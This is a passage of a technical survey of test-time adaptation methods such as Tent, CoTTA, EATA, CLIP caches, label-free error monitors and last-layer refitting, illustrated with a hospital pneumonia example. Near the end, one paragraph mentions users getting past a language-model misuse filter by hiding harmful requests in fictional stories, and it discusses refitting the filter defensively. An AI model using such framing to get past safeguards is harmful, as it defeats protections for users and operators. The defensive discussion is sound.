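Their method, SAR, therefore also tries to make the remaining bad updates less harmful. For each update, it finds the small change in the parameters that would raise the entropy most, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the unchanged parameters. Repeating this moves the parameters to values where small changes have little effect on the entropy, so one misleading input can do less damage. SAR also keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original parameters if the average falls too low. Such a low value would meet Tent's objective, but a collapsed network also produces it.

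*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) describes a successor, SAR², that also stores typical features for each class. It uses them to penalise updates that make the network's internal features collapse, because such a collapse can do harm that does not show in the output entropy.

### Slow teachers, anchors and resets

These methods assume a shift happens once, but a car's camera may pass through fog, then darkness, then rain, without any signal to the network that conditions have changed. Maharana and colleagues describe two problems that build up over such a stream. The network trains on its own mistakes, which leads to more mistakes, and the accumulated updates erase what it learned from the source data. Research on these problems is called continual test-time adaptation, and it grew quickly after the CoTTA method appeared in 2022.

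CoTTA keeps two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which are identical at the start. For each batch, the teacher makes predictions and the student takes a gradient step towards agreeing with them. The teacher's weights then move slightly towards the student's:

teacher = 0.999 × teacher + 0.001 × student

If one bad batch pushes the student's weights in the wrong direction, the teacher's weights move only a thousandth of the way toward them in that step, and would need about 690 batches to get halfway. When the source network has low confidence on an input, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of that input to get a steadier target.

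Updating the teacher slowly offers little protection against a persistent mistake. If the teacher keeps classifying fog as smoke, the student learns to do so too, and averaging the two networks doesn't correct the error. CoTTA therefore also resets a random selection of the student's weights to their source values after each batch. If each weight had a 1% chance of being selected, it would be reset about once every 100 batches on average. A later method, PETAL, estimates how much each weight matters to the predictions and resets those that matter least.

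Keeping two networks roughly doubles the memory needed, and the teacher is still derived from the failing network. CoDiRe, a 2026 method in the same survey, avoids the second problem by using a different model as the teacher. That model is CLIP, a large model trained on images and text, which CoDiRe leaves frozen.

Anchoring lets the weights change but charges a price for moving them away from their source values. EATA adds this penalty to its entropy loss:

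Σ ω(i) × (θ(i) − θ₀(i))²

Here θ(i) is an adjustable parameter, θ₀(i) is its original value and ω(i) measures its importance. To find ω, EATA runs unlabelled inputs from the source distribution through the original network, treats the network's predictions as labels and measures how sensitive the loss is to each parameter. In the hospital example, the source inputs could be scans from the old scanner. About 500 images are enough on ImageNet-C. With this penalty, EATA kept almost all of its accuracy on undamaged images through a sequence of 15 kinds of damage, while Tent lost accuracy on both damaged and undamaged images.

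An anchor is useful only if the source network is worth staying close to. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) examines a stream of changing damage so severe that ResNet-50 gets only 1.3% of images right. Existing methods kept pulling the adapted network towards this one at full strength. The paper's remedy multiplies the strength of the anchor by

R = 1 − H(source) / log C

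where H(source) is the entropy of the frozen source network's predictions. R is 1 if the source network is completely certain and 0 if it spreads its probability evenly over the classes.

On that stream, R weakened the anchor by a factor of 3.8, so the network that was almost always wrong kept about a quarter of the full pull because its predictions were far from uniform. R can't detect a network that is confidently wrong, and the paper confirms that the method loses its advantage in that case. Across three severity levels, the complete method, which includes several other additions, reduced ResNet-50's average error by about one percentage point compared with the strongest earlier method that uses resets.

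Resetting restores the original weights, which removes useful updates as well as harmful ones, so how often to reset is a compromise. Niu and colleagues tested Tent on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its error was 57.7% when updates accumulated but 61.0% when the network reset after every batch, which is worse than the 59.7% from recomputed statistics alone. RDumb resets on a fixed schedule, every 1,000 updates in the 2026 experiments, while ASR varies its resets according to how the adaptation is going.

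Resets did harm in one case from the same experiments. On the most severe stream, a vision transformer adapted with ROID, an anchored method, had an error of 76.0% without resets and 84.0% with ASR, close to the unadapted network's 86.6%. Every method with resets did worse there than ROID alone. Resets help when adaptation has made a network worse than it was at the start, but here they mostly discarded useful adaptation.

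### Preparing for adaptation during training

Tent and its successors update the network using its own predictions. Test-time training, which Yu Sun and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead uses a second task whose correct answers can be generated from the input without human labelling. Commonly, software rotates an image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts which rotation was used.

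Xiao and Snoek describe the procedure as splitting the network into three parts: shared early layers, a branch that predicts the class, and a branch that predicts the rotation. Training minimises the sum of both branches' losses on source data. In use, the software rotates a new image, updates the shared layers to improve the rotation branch's prediction, and then classifies the image with the updated shared layers and the original class branch.

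Unlike Tent, this doesn't reinforce the classifier's own predictions, but it relies on the two tasks needing the same features. If the network learns to recognise the orientation of blurred chest scans from the position of the shoulders, the features it uses to classify the lungs may not improve. Training too far on the second task can even make the network worse at the first. One successor, TTT++, therefore also keeps the distribution of the features close to the one from training. Another, TTT-MAE, hides parts of the image and trains the network to reconstruct them, which requires more of the image's content than predicting a rotation does.

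Much of the benefit of test-time training comes from accumulating updates over many inputs. In tests by Niu and colleagues on a damaged version of CIFAR-10, it reduced the average error from 22.8% to 15.6%, but only to 21.5% when the network was reset after each image. It also needed more computation than Tent, with 20 gradient calculations per image on ImageNet-C compared with Tent's one. The manufacturer has to build in the second branch before selling the network, so hospital B can't add it afterwards.

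### Adapting without gradients

Calculating gradients takes time and requires storing the intermediate results of many layers, which may not fit in a small device's memory. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) distinguishes work done before a prediction, which delays the answer, from work done after it, which delays the next batch. It sorts existing methods by whether they change the input, the network's internal activations, its output or its parameters. Only changes to the parameters usually involve gradients.

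Input adaptation changes the input to look like source data. One method uses a diffusion model, an image generator, to convert a damaged photograph into something like a clean one, which the unchanged classifier then labels. This can't corrupt the classifier's weights, but Niu and colleagues found it less competitive on images damaged by blur or weather than on those damaged by noise. It is also slow. Sreeram and colleagues cite a measurement in which this kind of adaptation took 810 times as long as ordinary prediction.

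LAME, which Boudiaf and colleagues published in 2022, adjusts the output probabilities for a batch so that inputs with similar internal features get similar predictions, while staying close to the network's original predictions. If a patient's predicted probability of illness is 45% but their scan resembles several at 80%, LAME would raise that probability. NEO, a 2025 method by Murphy and colleagues, re-centres the features before the last layer turns them into class scores. This is close to replacing the mean in a normalisation layer, so a change in the proportion of ill patients could cause similar errors.

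FOA adds a few extra vectors, called a prompt, to the sequence of vectors that a transformer uses to represent an image. It searches for a better prompt by scoring several candidates and drawing the next ones from around those that scored better. This needs only forward passes through the network, with no backpropagation. Maharana and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy modest for the computation saved. *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also avoids backpropagation, but for data streams that keep changing.

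FOA needs no gradients, but it must insert vectors into the network and read its internal features. Some manufacturers sell only a service that takes in a scan and returns probabilities, so FOA cannot be used there. For that setting, Maharana and colleagues know of no method that adapts well without labels and is efficient enough to be practical.

### Changing a prompt or a cache

CLIP and similar vision-language models have no fixed list of classes. One part of the model turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for text, such as "a photo of a cat". To classify an image, the software finds the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. This design offers new places to adapt the classifier. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) sorts the methods into those that optimise parameters, those that store past inputs and those that do neither.

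Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) replaces the words around the class name in the prompt with adjustable vectors, and optimises these rather than the model's own parameters. For each image, it makes many altered copies, for example by cropping, and adjusts the vectors to make the average prediction over the copies more confident. It then classifies the image and discards the changes, so neither mistakes nor useful adjustments carry over to the next image. Every image requires its own gradient calculation.

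TDA keeps a cache instead. When CLIP classifies an image with high confidence, TDA stores the image's vector under the predicted class. A later image that resembles several images stored under "cat" gets a higher score for "cat", even if it matches the text poorly. A second, negative cache helps suppress unreliable predictions. None of CLIP's parameters change, so the method needs no gradients.

*Efficient Test-time Adaptation through Candidate Verification and Divergence Shifts* (Oh, Kang and Ryu, 2026) introduces TTC, a method that uses stored vectors to check CLIP's answer. TTC takes the three classes CLIP ranks highest and keeps up to 16 stored vectors for each. For each class, it measures how well a combination of the stored vectors can reproduce the new input's vector, and how much adding that vector would change the class's relation to the other two. It then chooses the class that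 fits best and changes least. The correct class should already contain similar examples, so one more should make little difference.

With the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 56.6% without adaptation, 57.9% with TPT, 61.1% with TDA and 64.0% with TTC. Adaptation still lowered accuracy on some datasets. On satellite images, with a transformer version of CLIP, TPT lowered accuracy from 47.0% to 42.4%, while TDA raised it to 58.0%. Agreement among altered copies of one image, which TPT relies on, shows that the model is consistent but not that it is correct.

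Caches have a similar problem. Without labelled examples, TTC fills its store according to the model's predictions, and when a class is full, it drops the entry with the lowest confidence. A confidently misclassified image can therefore replace a correctly classified one that the model was less sure about. The contents also depend on the order in which images arrive. Oh and colleagues average their results over three random orders, but a hospital sees its patients in only one order. In winter, it may see a long run of pneumonia cases before the store has many healthy scans.

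## When updating from unlabelled inputs helps and when it harms

Researchers usually report the benefit of test-time adaptation as an average over many kinds of image damage, which can hide the cases where it makes a classifier worse. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, looked at each case separately. They used CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of damage to the CIFAR-10 photographs at five severities, giving 75 conditions of 10,000 images each. In every condition they compared an unadapted network with three adapted copies: one that only recomputed its normalisation statistics, one that ran Tent, and one that ran their own version of EATA. Each copy started afresh in each condition and processed 200 images at a time. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

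| Severity | Unadapted | Recomputed statistics | Tent | EATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
| 5 (worst) | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 79.7 |

Recomputing the statistics produced most of the gain. At the worst severity it added 23 points, and Tent's gradient steps added about two more. Gains were largest for noise, at 26 to 28 points, and only about 5 points for weather effects such as fog and snow.

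Tent lowered accuracy in 6 of the 75 conditions, and the other two methods each lowered it in 7. All of these were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. The losses were small. On the mildest brightness change, accuracy fell by 1.14 points with Tent and by 0.79 with recomputed statistics. A mean over 200 images is noisier than one over the whole training set, so when there is almost nothing to correct, replacing the old mean probably just adds noise.

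EATA did almost nothing beyond recomputing the statistics, and its accuracy differed from that simpler method's by only 0.09 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha attribute this to its reliability filter, but the more likely cause is its other filter, which rejects images whose outputs are too similar to the average of earlier outputs. They set the limit for this filter at a cosine similarity of 0.05, where 1 means identical directions. If the average is spread evenly over ten classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or 0.32, and less confident ones score higher, so the filter rejects every image. With 1,000 classes, a fully confident prediction scores 0.03 and passes.

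Batch size affected the methods differently. On a subset of six kinds of damage, accuracy with recomputed statistics rose steadily from 82.3% with batches of 32 to 83.6% with batches of 512. Tent's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.1% at 128, then fell to 84.8% at 512. Larger batches give steadier statistics but fewer updates, since 10,000 images make 313 batches of 32 and only 20 of 512. That trade-off fits the results, though nobody varied the number of updates separately to confirm it. Large batches would also be hard to use in a hospital, since a department that scans 40 chests a day needs more than three days to collect 128 scans.

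### Why Tent collapses in one study and not in another

Guha Majumdar and Saha also tested the network on 256 batches of images with six kinds of severe damage, without resetting it. Tent scored 74.4% on the first block of noisy images and 76.4% when the same noise returned 160 batches later, so it showed no sign of collapse.

In *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, Li and Shelhamer (2026) ran Tent through all 15 kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C without resetting the network between them. Its accuracy was 9.6%, about half the unadapted network's 18.2%. In the *Tempora* experiments, Sreeram and colleagues used the same type of network, severity and batch size, but reset the network before each new kind of corruption, and Tent reached 42.9%. The collapse therefore seems to come from updates that accumulate across many kinds of corruption.

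The CIFAR-10-C stream was probably too short to show this. It allowed 256 updates, whereas 15 sets of 50,000 ImageNet-C images in batches of 64 allow about 11,700. Tent also learned from better predictions on CIFAR-10-C, because the unadapted network was right more than half the time even at the highest severity. On ImageNet-C, a batch of 64 images can include only a small fraction of the 1,000 classes, so each update rests on an unrepresentative sample. Because the two studies differ in all three respects, we can't tell from them how much each difference matters.

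### When predictions have a deadline

The usual tests set no time limit. Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods on ImageNet-C under 16 time limits and 15 kinds of image corruption, which makes 240 comparisons. In the strictest test of one type, a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds, about as long as the unadapted network needs to process one. A method still processing one batch misses any that arrive in the meantime.

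| Method | Time per batch (ms) | Batches processed (%) | Accuracy on those (%) | Correct out of all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 38.7 | 100 | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Recomputed statistics | 41.1 | 97.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 97.1 | 41.2 | 40.3 | 16.6 |
| ETA (EATA without its anchor) | 97.7 | 41.0 | 45.6 | 18.7 |
| CMF | 160.1 | 25.1 | 46.0 | 11.5 |
| SAR | 195.2 | 20.6 | 37.6 | 7.8 |

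CMF, a gradient-based method from 2024, was most accurate on 10 of the 15 kinds of damage when time was unlimited. Under time limits, it came first in only 29 of the 240 comparisons and did worse than no adaptation in 79. ETA came first in 103, mostly under moderate limits. When batches arrived four times more slowly, the ranking was almost the same as without a limit. The ranking also changed with the network and the hardware, so a deployer has to time the methods on its own machines. A delay of a fifth of a second matters for a car's camera but not for a hospital that takes a scan every few minutes.

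Another type of test showed that stopping the updates can leave a network far worse than the original. It gave each method a fixed total of extra computing time and stopped its updates when that ran out. With one second, the gradient-based methods reached their limit within the first 50 or so of 781 batches, most of them within 20. All but one then fell to 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to the normalisation statistics, which the methods had collected from too few batches before stopping. The exception, SHOT-IM, had kept the statistics from training and stayed at 32.2%.

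### Whether lower entropy means fewer errors

Entropy minimisation helps only if the changes that make predictions more confident also make them more accurate. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, turn this into a number they call alignment. Let ψ be the loss that a method minimises without labels, such as entropy, and let ℓ be the loss it would minimise if it had the labels. The gradient ∇ of a loss lists its derivatives with respect to the adjustable parameters. In their experiments, the alignment is

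α = ⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ / ‖∇ℓ‖²

The numerator is the dot product of the two gradients. A small step that lowers the entropy also lowers the true loss if α is positive, but raises it if α is negative.

Suppose again that the only adjustable parameter is a shift added to every patient's score, and that the network gives every patient in a batch an 80% probability of pneumonia. The derivative of the entropy is −0.22, so Tent raises the scores. The derivative of the true loss is 0.8 minus the share of these patients who are ill. If 90% are ill, the network was underconfident, this derivative is −0.1, and raising the scores improves the predictions. If 60% are ill, the network was overconfident, the derivative is +0.2, and raising the scores makes the predictions worse.

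Zhou and colleagues then ask how many batches a network needs to recover after a shift. They count it as recovered once its loss stays, with high probability, within a margin ε of the loss at the best parameters that the unlabelled objective can find nearby. Up to a logarithmic factor, and if the two losses are well aligned, the number of batches grows in proportion to

C / (B × α² × ε)

B is the batch size, and C measures how strongly successive inputs depend on each other. Halving the alignment therefore quadruples the recovery time, and doubling the batch size halves it. In a simulation with batches of 16, recovery took 19 batches at an alignment of 0.2, 77 at 0.1 and 322 at 0.05. With the alignment held at 0.2, recovery took 324 batches at a batch size of 1, 82 at 4 and 19 at 16. Larger batches reduced the number of updates, but the number of inputs stayed above 300.

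The simulation was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, but real networks may not satisfy them. The proofs require the unlabelled loss to have a single bowl-shaped minimum near the original parameters. In the pneumonia example, entropy has no such minimum because it keeps falling as all the scores rise. Recovery is also judged against what minimising the unlabelled objective can achieve, so a network can "recover" and still be inaccurate.

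### What correlated inputs do

Patients do not arrive in random order. An outbreak brings many similar cases within a few days, and consecutive frames from a car's camera show the same road. The theory accounts for this with

C = 1 + 4√ϱ / (1 − √ϱ)

where ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the dependence between inputs fades more slowly. If ϱ is 0.25, C is 5, and a batch of 64 is worth about 13 independent inputs. In the theory this only slows recovery, because the proofs assume positive alignment throughout.

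Correlation can also reverse the alignment in practice. Zhou and colleagues reordered ImageNet-C so that images of the same class tended to arrive together. In random order, the alignment was +0.171 and Tent gained 14.7 points. With the strongest grouping, the alignment was −0.028 and Tent lost 12.7 points. It did not help with any of the 15 kinds of damage under that grouping.

The likely explanation is that recomputed statistics hide an illness that the whole batch shares. Suppose every patient in a batch has pneumonia, but the network gives each a probability of only 20%. Lowering these probabilities reduces entropy, so Tent lowers them, whereas training on the labels would raise them. The next batch of ill patients then gets even lower probabilities.

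The sign of the alignment separated success from failure in these experiments, but its size was a poor predictor of the gain across datasets. CIFAR-10-C had the lowest alignment of three benchmarks (0.066) but the largest gain (23 points), while CIFAR-100-C had an alignment of 0.705 and a gain of 14 points. Calculating the alignment requires labels, so a hospital with only unlabelled scans can't use it to decide whether to adapt.

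### A better objective but no better detector

Choosing the right inputs to learn from might avoid these problems. In *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in anomaly detection, where software checks sensor readings for signs of a fault. Their detector, an autoencoder, compresses the readings and then reconstructs them. It learns from mostly normal readings, so a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly.

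Normal readings drift as equipment ages or conditions change, so a method can adapt an anomaly detector by reducing its error on incoming readings that look normal. Because some of these may be undetected anomalies, Mao and colleagues compared a practical version, which updates on readings with low error, with one that uses labels to update only on truly normal readings. They ran both on nine datasets with four optimiser settings and five random seeds (180 combinations), and counted a gain as clear when a standard score for ranking anomalies above normal readings rose by more than half a percentage point.

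Of the 180 combinations, both versions gained in 27, only the version that used the labels gained in 63, and neither gained clearly in 90. A better way of choosing readings might have helped in those 63 cases. The results varied greatly between datasets. With labels, the average change was +12.2 points on data from a water-treatment plant and −8.8 points on data from sensors worn by people with Parkinson's disease. Because there were only nine datasets, the proportions of combinations in each group are uncertain. The 95% interval for the share that neither version helped is 19% to 81%.

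In all 180 combinations, the updates reduced the reconstruction error on the normal readings they used, as intended. But in 75 of them, the detector ranked anomalies worse than before. Suppose a normal reading has an error of 5 and an anomaly an error of 6. If an update lowers these to 4 and 3, the detector reconstructs both better but now ranks the normal reading as more suspicious. Choosing clean data to learn from doesn't rule this out, because the objective doesn't include the ranking.

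### Inputs from unknown classes

Some inputs belong to none of the classes a network was trained to recognise. At Hospital B, these may include a scan showing a lung tumour or a misfiled knee scan. Tent updates the network on these scans too, which makes it more confident that they show one of the classes it was trained on.

Li and Shelhamer measured the effect by mixing damaged CIFAR-10 images with an equal number of damaged photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Tent still raised accuracy on the known classes, from 81.7% to 85.3%. But it made unknown images harder to spot. The probability that the network is less confident about a random unknown image than about a random known one fell from 78% to 70% (guessing would give 50%).

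UniEnt, a method designed for this situation, lowers prediction entropy on inputs it classifies as known and raises it on the rest. It increased that probability to 87% with nearly the same accuracy on known classes. However, its filter rejected only 77% of the house numbers. It also rejected many known images, so only 68.5% of all known images were both accepted and correctly classified.

ImageNet-C was harder because the unknown images showed objects similar to the known ones. When half of the images were unknown, the OSTTA method raised accuracy on the known classes from 18.2% to 38.3%, but using its confidence to separate known from unknown images was worse than guessing, at 43%. Accuracy generally fell as the share of unknown images rose. When that share went from 25% to 75%, SAR's accuracy fell from 29.6% to 18.4% on a network with batch normalisation, but stayed at about 55% on a transformer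 with layer normalisation, which does not average over the batch.

Hostile inputs are a more serious version of this problem because an attacker can choose them to do as much damage as possible. Inputs share adapted parameters and batch statistics, so an attacker who can submit a few of them can affect the predictions for everyone else. In a batch of eight patients, replacing one oxygen reading of 91 with a false 19 lowers the mean by 9 points, three times the error of the faulty sensor. Limits on plausible values would prevent that, but an attacker could make many smaller changes instead.

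### Choosing when to use an update

A deployer can compute an update and then choose not to use it. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller called PORTAL that makes this choice for each batch. It runs the unadapted network alongside one or more adapted versions, records their predictions, and then collects the true labels of a few inputs.

Each label can be used to score every version of the classifier, but only inputs on which the versions disagree help show which is better. If two versions disagree on 8 of 100 patients, the diagnoses of the other 92 don't help determine which is better. PORTAL stops requesting labels when those left in its budget couldn't change which version it selects.

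Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs and tested it on a collection that also contains paintings, cartoons and sketches. One version recomputed its statistics and averaged its predictions over each image and its mirror image. This version worked well when the images arrived in mixed order, but when they arrived grouped by class, its accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% for the unadapted network. PORTAL reached 51.3%, mostly by not adapting.

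In another test on the same collection, always using an adapted version lost 5.8 points, while deciding from three labels per batch whether to use it gained 2.3 points (1.8 excluding the labelled images). On a different collection, deciding this way reduced the loss from 11.3 points to 0.4, which was still slightly worse than not adapting. Selective use can also reduce the gain when adapting helps. On ImageNet-C, always adapting gained 1.4 points and selective use gained 0.6.

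A few labels are often not enough to identify the better version. In a comparison between two good versions, 75 labels still left a 24–39% chance of picking the worse one. Old labels can also mislead. In a simulation where the relation between predictions and labels suddenly reversed, a controller that weighted all past labels equally kept its old choice, and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 22.5%. Gradually discounting old labels brought accuracy back to 67.7%. If the labelled cases are unrepresentative, adding more of them can increase confidence in the wrong choice.

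An update that helps now may hurt later. When Zhang, Li and colleagues kept an update instead of undoing it, accuracy rose by 0.23 points on the current batch but fell by 0.20 on the next. Using the adapted predictions for a single batch and then discarding the update avoids this drop.

### Monitoring errors without labels

Hospitals often learn the true diagnosis late or never, so they need a way to detect a classifier's failure from its predictions alone. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) developed an alarm that needs labelled cases from the source distribution (they used 1,000) but none from the new site.

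The monitor first uses the source cases to set a level of confidence below which it counts a prediction as doubtful, choosing the level that best separates wrong predictions from right ones. For plain error rates, it then relies on roughly this bound:

error at the new site ≥ share of doubtful predictions there − share at the source that were doubtful but right

Suppose the network's error rate at hospital A is 10%, and 5% of its predictions there are doubtful but right. If 30% of its predictions at hospital B are doubtful, the bound puts the error rate there at 25% or more (30% minus 5%). With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off when this bound is above 15%, as it is here. The real monitor adds margins for random variation, wide enough to keep the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, which was 20% in the experiments.

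The bound depends on the assumption that the share of doubtful but correct predictions at hospital B exceeds the share at hospital A by no more than the share of confident mistakes at hospital B. A new scanner that lowered the network's confidence without adding errors would break this assumption and could cause a false alarm. Schirmer and colleagues found that the assumption nearly always held for adapted networks in their tests, but checking it at a new site requires labels.

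The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. If hospital B's scanner makes the network confidently wrong, few of its predictions are uncertain and the alarm doesn't go off. No monitor that uses only unlabelled inputs can rule this out, for the same reason that no method can distinguish the two laboratory codes.

Tent makes predictions more confident over time, so a fixed cut-off would miss errors. The monitor therefore runs each updated network on the stored source cases and sets a new cut-off. This also helps it detect collapse, because a network that gives every patient the same diagnosis gets many of the stored cases wrong, and the new cut-off then marks more of its predictions as doubtful. When Schirmer and colleagues made Tent collapse by using a very large step size, the alarm went off soon afterwards. On ImageNet-C images with the most severe noise, it went off within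 25 batches for all the adaptation methods they tested.

The monitor can take much longer to raise an alarm after a long period of low error, because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If the error rate has been 10% for 900 batches and then jumps to 40%, the average takes another 180 batches to pass 15%. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that such delays may be too long where a late alarm does more harm than a false one.

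A simpler warning sign is that the network starts predicting only a few classes. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that, without labels, this looks the same as a real run of patients with one disease. It proposes resetting in either case, because a run of one class also biases the updates. In its experiments, a lower threshold for resetting improved accuracy.

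### Going back to the unadapted network

An alarm means the adapted network's error is probably too high, but the unadapted network's error may be even higher. When Schirmer and colleagues gradually increased the noise in a stream of images, the unadapted network passed the error limit before the network adapted with Tent did. Switching back to the unadapted network when Tent's alarm went off would have raised the error further.

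The stored source cases can help distinguish the two situations. If the updated network now does little better than chance on them, adaptation has probably ruined it, and the manufacturer should restore the original. If it still does well on them, the new site has probably changed more than adaptation can handle, and the hospital should stop relying on the predictions until it has some confirmed diagnoses. A moderate drop is ambiguous, because a network can lose some accuracy on the old scanner's images while improving on the new one's.

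A hospital can decide in advance not to adapt on some batches. For example, a follow-up clinic that sees only patients with confirmed pneumonia will produce one-class batches that distort the statistics, and the hospital can use its appointment system to identify those patients before their scans arrive. Whenever the hospital reverts to the original classifier, it needs to restore the whole network, including its normalisation statistics, rather than just switch off the updates.

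## Adapting with a few labelled examples

If hospital B confirms the diagnoses of some of its own patients, it can use them to repair the network as well as to check it. Labels show how the inputs relate to disease at the new site, so they can reveal concept shift, which may not be detectable from unlabelled inputs. One confirmed diagnosis is enough to determine which of the two laboratory codes the hospital uses. A healthy patient with a low oxygen reading would suggest that the new sensor is at fault. If it is, three confirmed diagnoses among patients with low readings will include at least one healthy patient 98% of the time.

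In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested a shift that can be detected only with labels. Their CIFAR-Flip task keeps the CIFAR-10 photographs but reverses the numbering of the ten classes, so that class 0 becomes class 9 and class 1 becomes class 8. The original network's accuracy on this task was 0%. They then fine-tuned the network (continued training it from its existing parameters) on images with the new labels. Accuracy rose to 85.9% when every parameter could change and to 93.8% when only the last layer could.

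Real concept shift is usually messier. In tabular data, it often comes from a variable that nobody recorded, as when two hospitals have different vaccination rates but neither records who is vaccinated. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 7,650 pairs of source and target distributions in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*. They wrote each row out as text, used a large language model to turn it into a vector of numbers (an embedding), and trained classifiers on these vectors. The embeddings alone did not make the classifiers consistently more robust, but even 32 labelled target rows were enough to adapt the classifiers well.

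### Refitting the last layer

A network's last layer only computes a weighted sum of the earlier layers' features, so a network that has learned a reliable feature can still fail at a new site by giving too much weight to an unreliable one.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite an earlier finding that pneumonia networks relied on metal tokens that particular hospitals place in their X-rays. Suppose that at hospital A the token appears mostly on scans of ill patients, and the network's score is

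1 × (cloudy lung) + 3 × (token) − 2

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. A patient with a cloudy lung and no token gets a score of −1, or a 27% probability of pneumonia. A patient with clear lungs and a token gets 73%. At hospital B the token has nothing to do with disease, so a refit on its patients might give 4 × (cloudy lung) − 2. The same two patients then get 88% and 12%. The earlier layers have not changed, since they already detected cloudy lungs.

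Kirichenko and colleagues call their version deep feature reweighting. It has three steps:

1. Run the labelled examples through the frozen network and store the features that reach the last layer.
2. Discard the old last layer.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the stored features.

They tested it on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and waterbirds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. About 95% of the training images pair a bird with its usual background. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any of the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary network scored 73.8% on this measure, but 93.7% when the same birds were shown on plain grey, so it had learned to recognise the birds. In the main experiment, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by how common each combination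 was in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps on typical images.

But Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reliable feature was hard to recover when the unreliable one was much simpler and had predicted the training labels perfectly. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

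### Which examples to label

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested whether refitting helps even when the new examples have the same imbalance as the training data, as earlier researchers had reported. They varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, both in training and in refitting. Refitting clearly beat ordinary training only when the refitting data were better balanced than the training data, and it made little or no difference when the balance was the same. Its benefit seems to come mainly from the better-balanced data, which refitting can use with little computation.

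For hospital B, this makes the choice of patients as important as their number. If only 1% of patients have both pneumonia and no token, the hospital would have to diagnose about 5,000 random patients to find 50 such patients. But the token is visible on a scan before the diagnosis is known, so the hospital can pick enough scans without one.

Another approach, automatic feature reweighting, weights each labelled example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability the old network assigned to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 10% counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 90%. This gives rare groups more influence without anyone having to identify them, but wrongly labelled examples also gain influence.

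Text classifiers have similar problems. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a toxic-comment filter that made more errors on some combinations of toxicity and mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. Its lowest accuracy on any combination rose from 55.6% to 70.1%, but its average accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. The refit drew on a pool of about 45,000 labelled comments, so it is weak evidence about what ten examples could do.

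When users find a new way around a misuse filter, which screens requests to a language model, the filter's operator may have only ten examples to work with. Suppose users start hiding harmful requests inside fictional stories, and the operator refits the filter on ten of these. Without some harmless stories among the examples, the filter may learn to block fiction. *SpurAudio* (2026) found a comparable weakness in audio classifiers that learn from one or five examples per class. The more strongly background noise was associated with particular classes, the more accuracy these classifiers lost when that association changed.

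### More features than examples

ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, far more than the patients a hospital is likely to label. Suppose each feature were on or off at random, regardless of disease. The chance that a given feature matches the diagnoses of ten patients is 1 in 1,024, so about two of the 2,048 would match all ten. A classifier that relied on one of them would classify those ten patients correctly but do no better than chance on new patients. With twenty labelled patients, the expected number of such features falls to 0.002.

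Kirichenko and colleagues had about 500 examples for refitting on Waterbirds, a quarter of the number of features, so they added a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes most weights to zero. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. They also fitted the layer to ten different balanced samples and averaged the weights. On CelebA, where the network classifies celebrity faces by hair colour, a single fit reached 85% and an average of three reached 88.6%.

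The source data can also reduce overfitting, if the manufacturer still has them. *Project and Probe* (2023) uses them to find perpendicular directions in the feature space that predict the source labels. It then fits a linear classifier to the target examples using only those directions. With few target labels, this improved performance by 5–15% over methods such as an ordinary refit. MixPro, by Xue, Payani and colleagues, instead blends the embeddings of many source examples with those of the few target examples. The classifier then trains on this larger set, so the peculiarities of any one target example have less effect.

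### Tuning other layers

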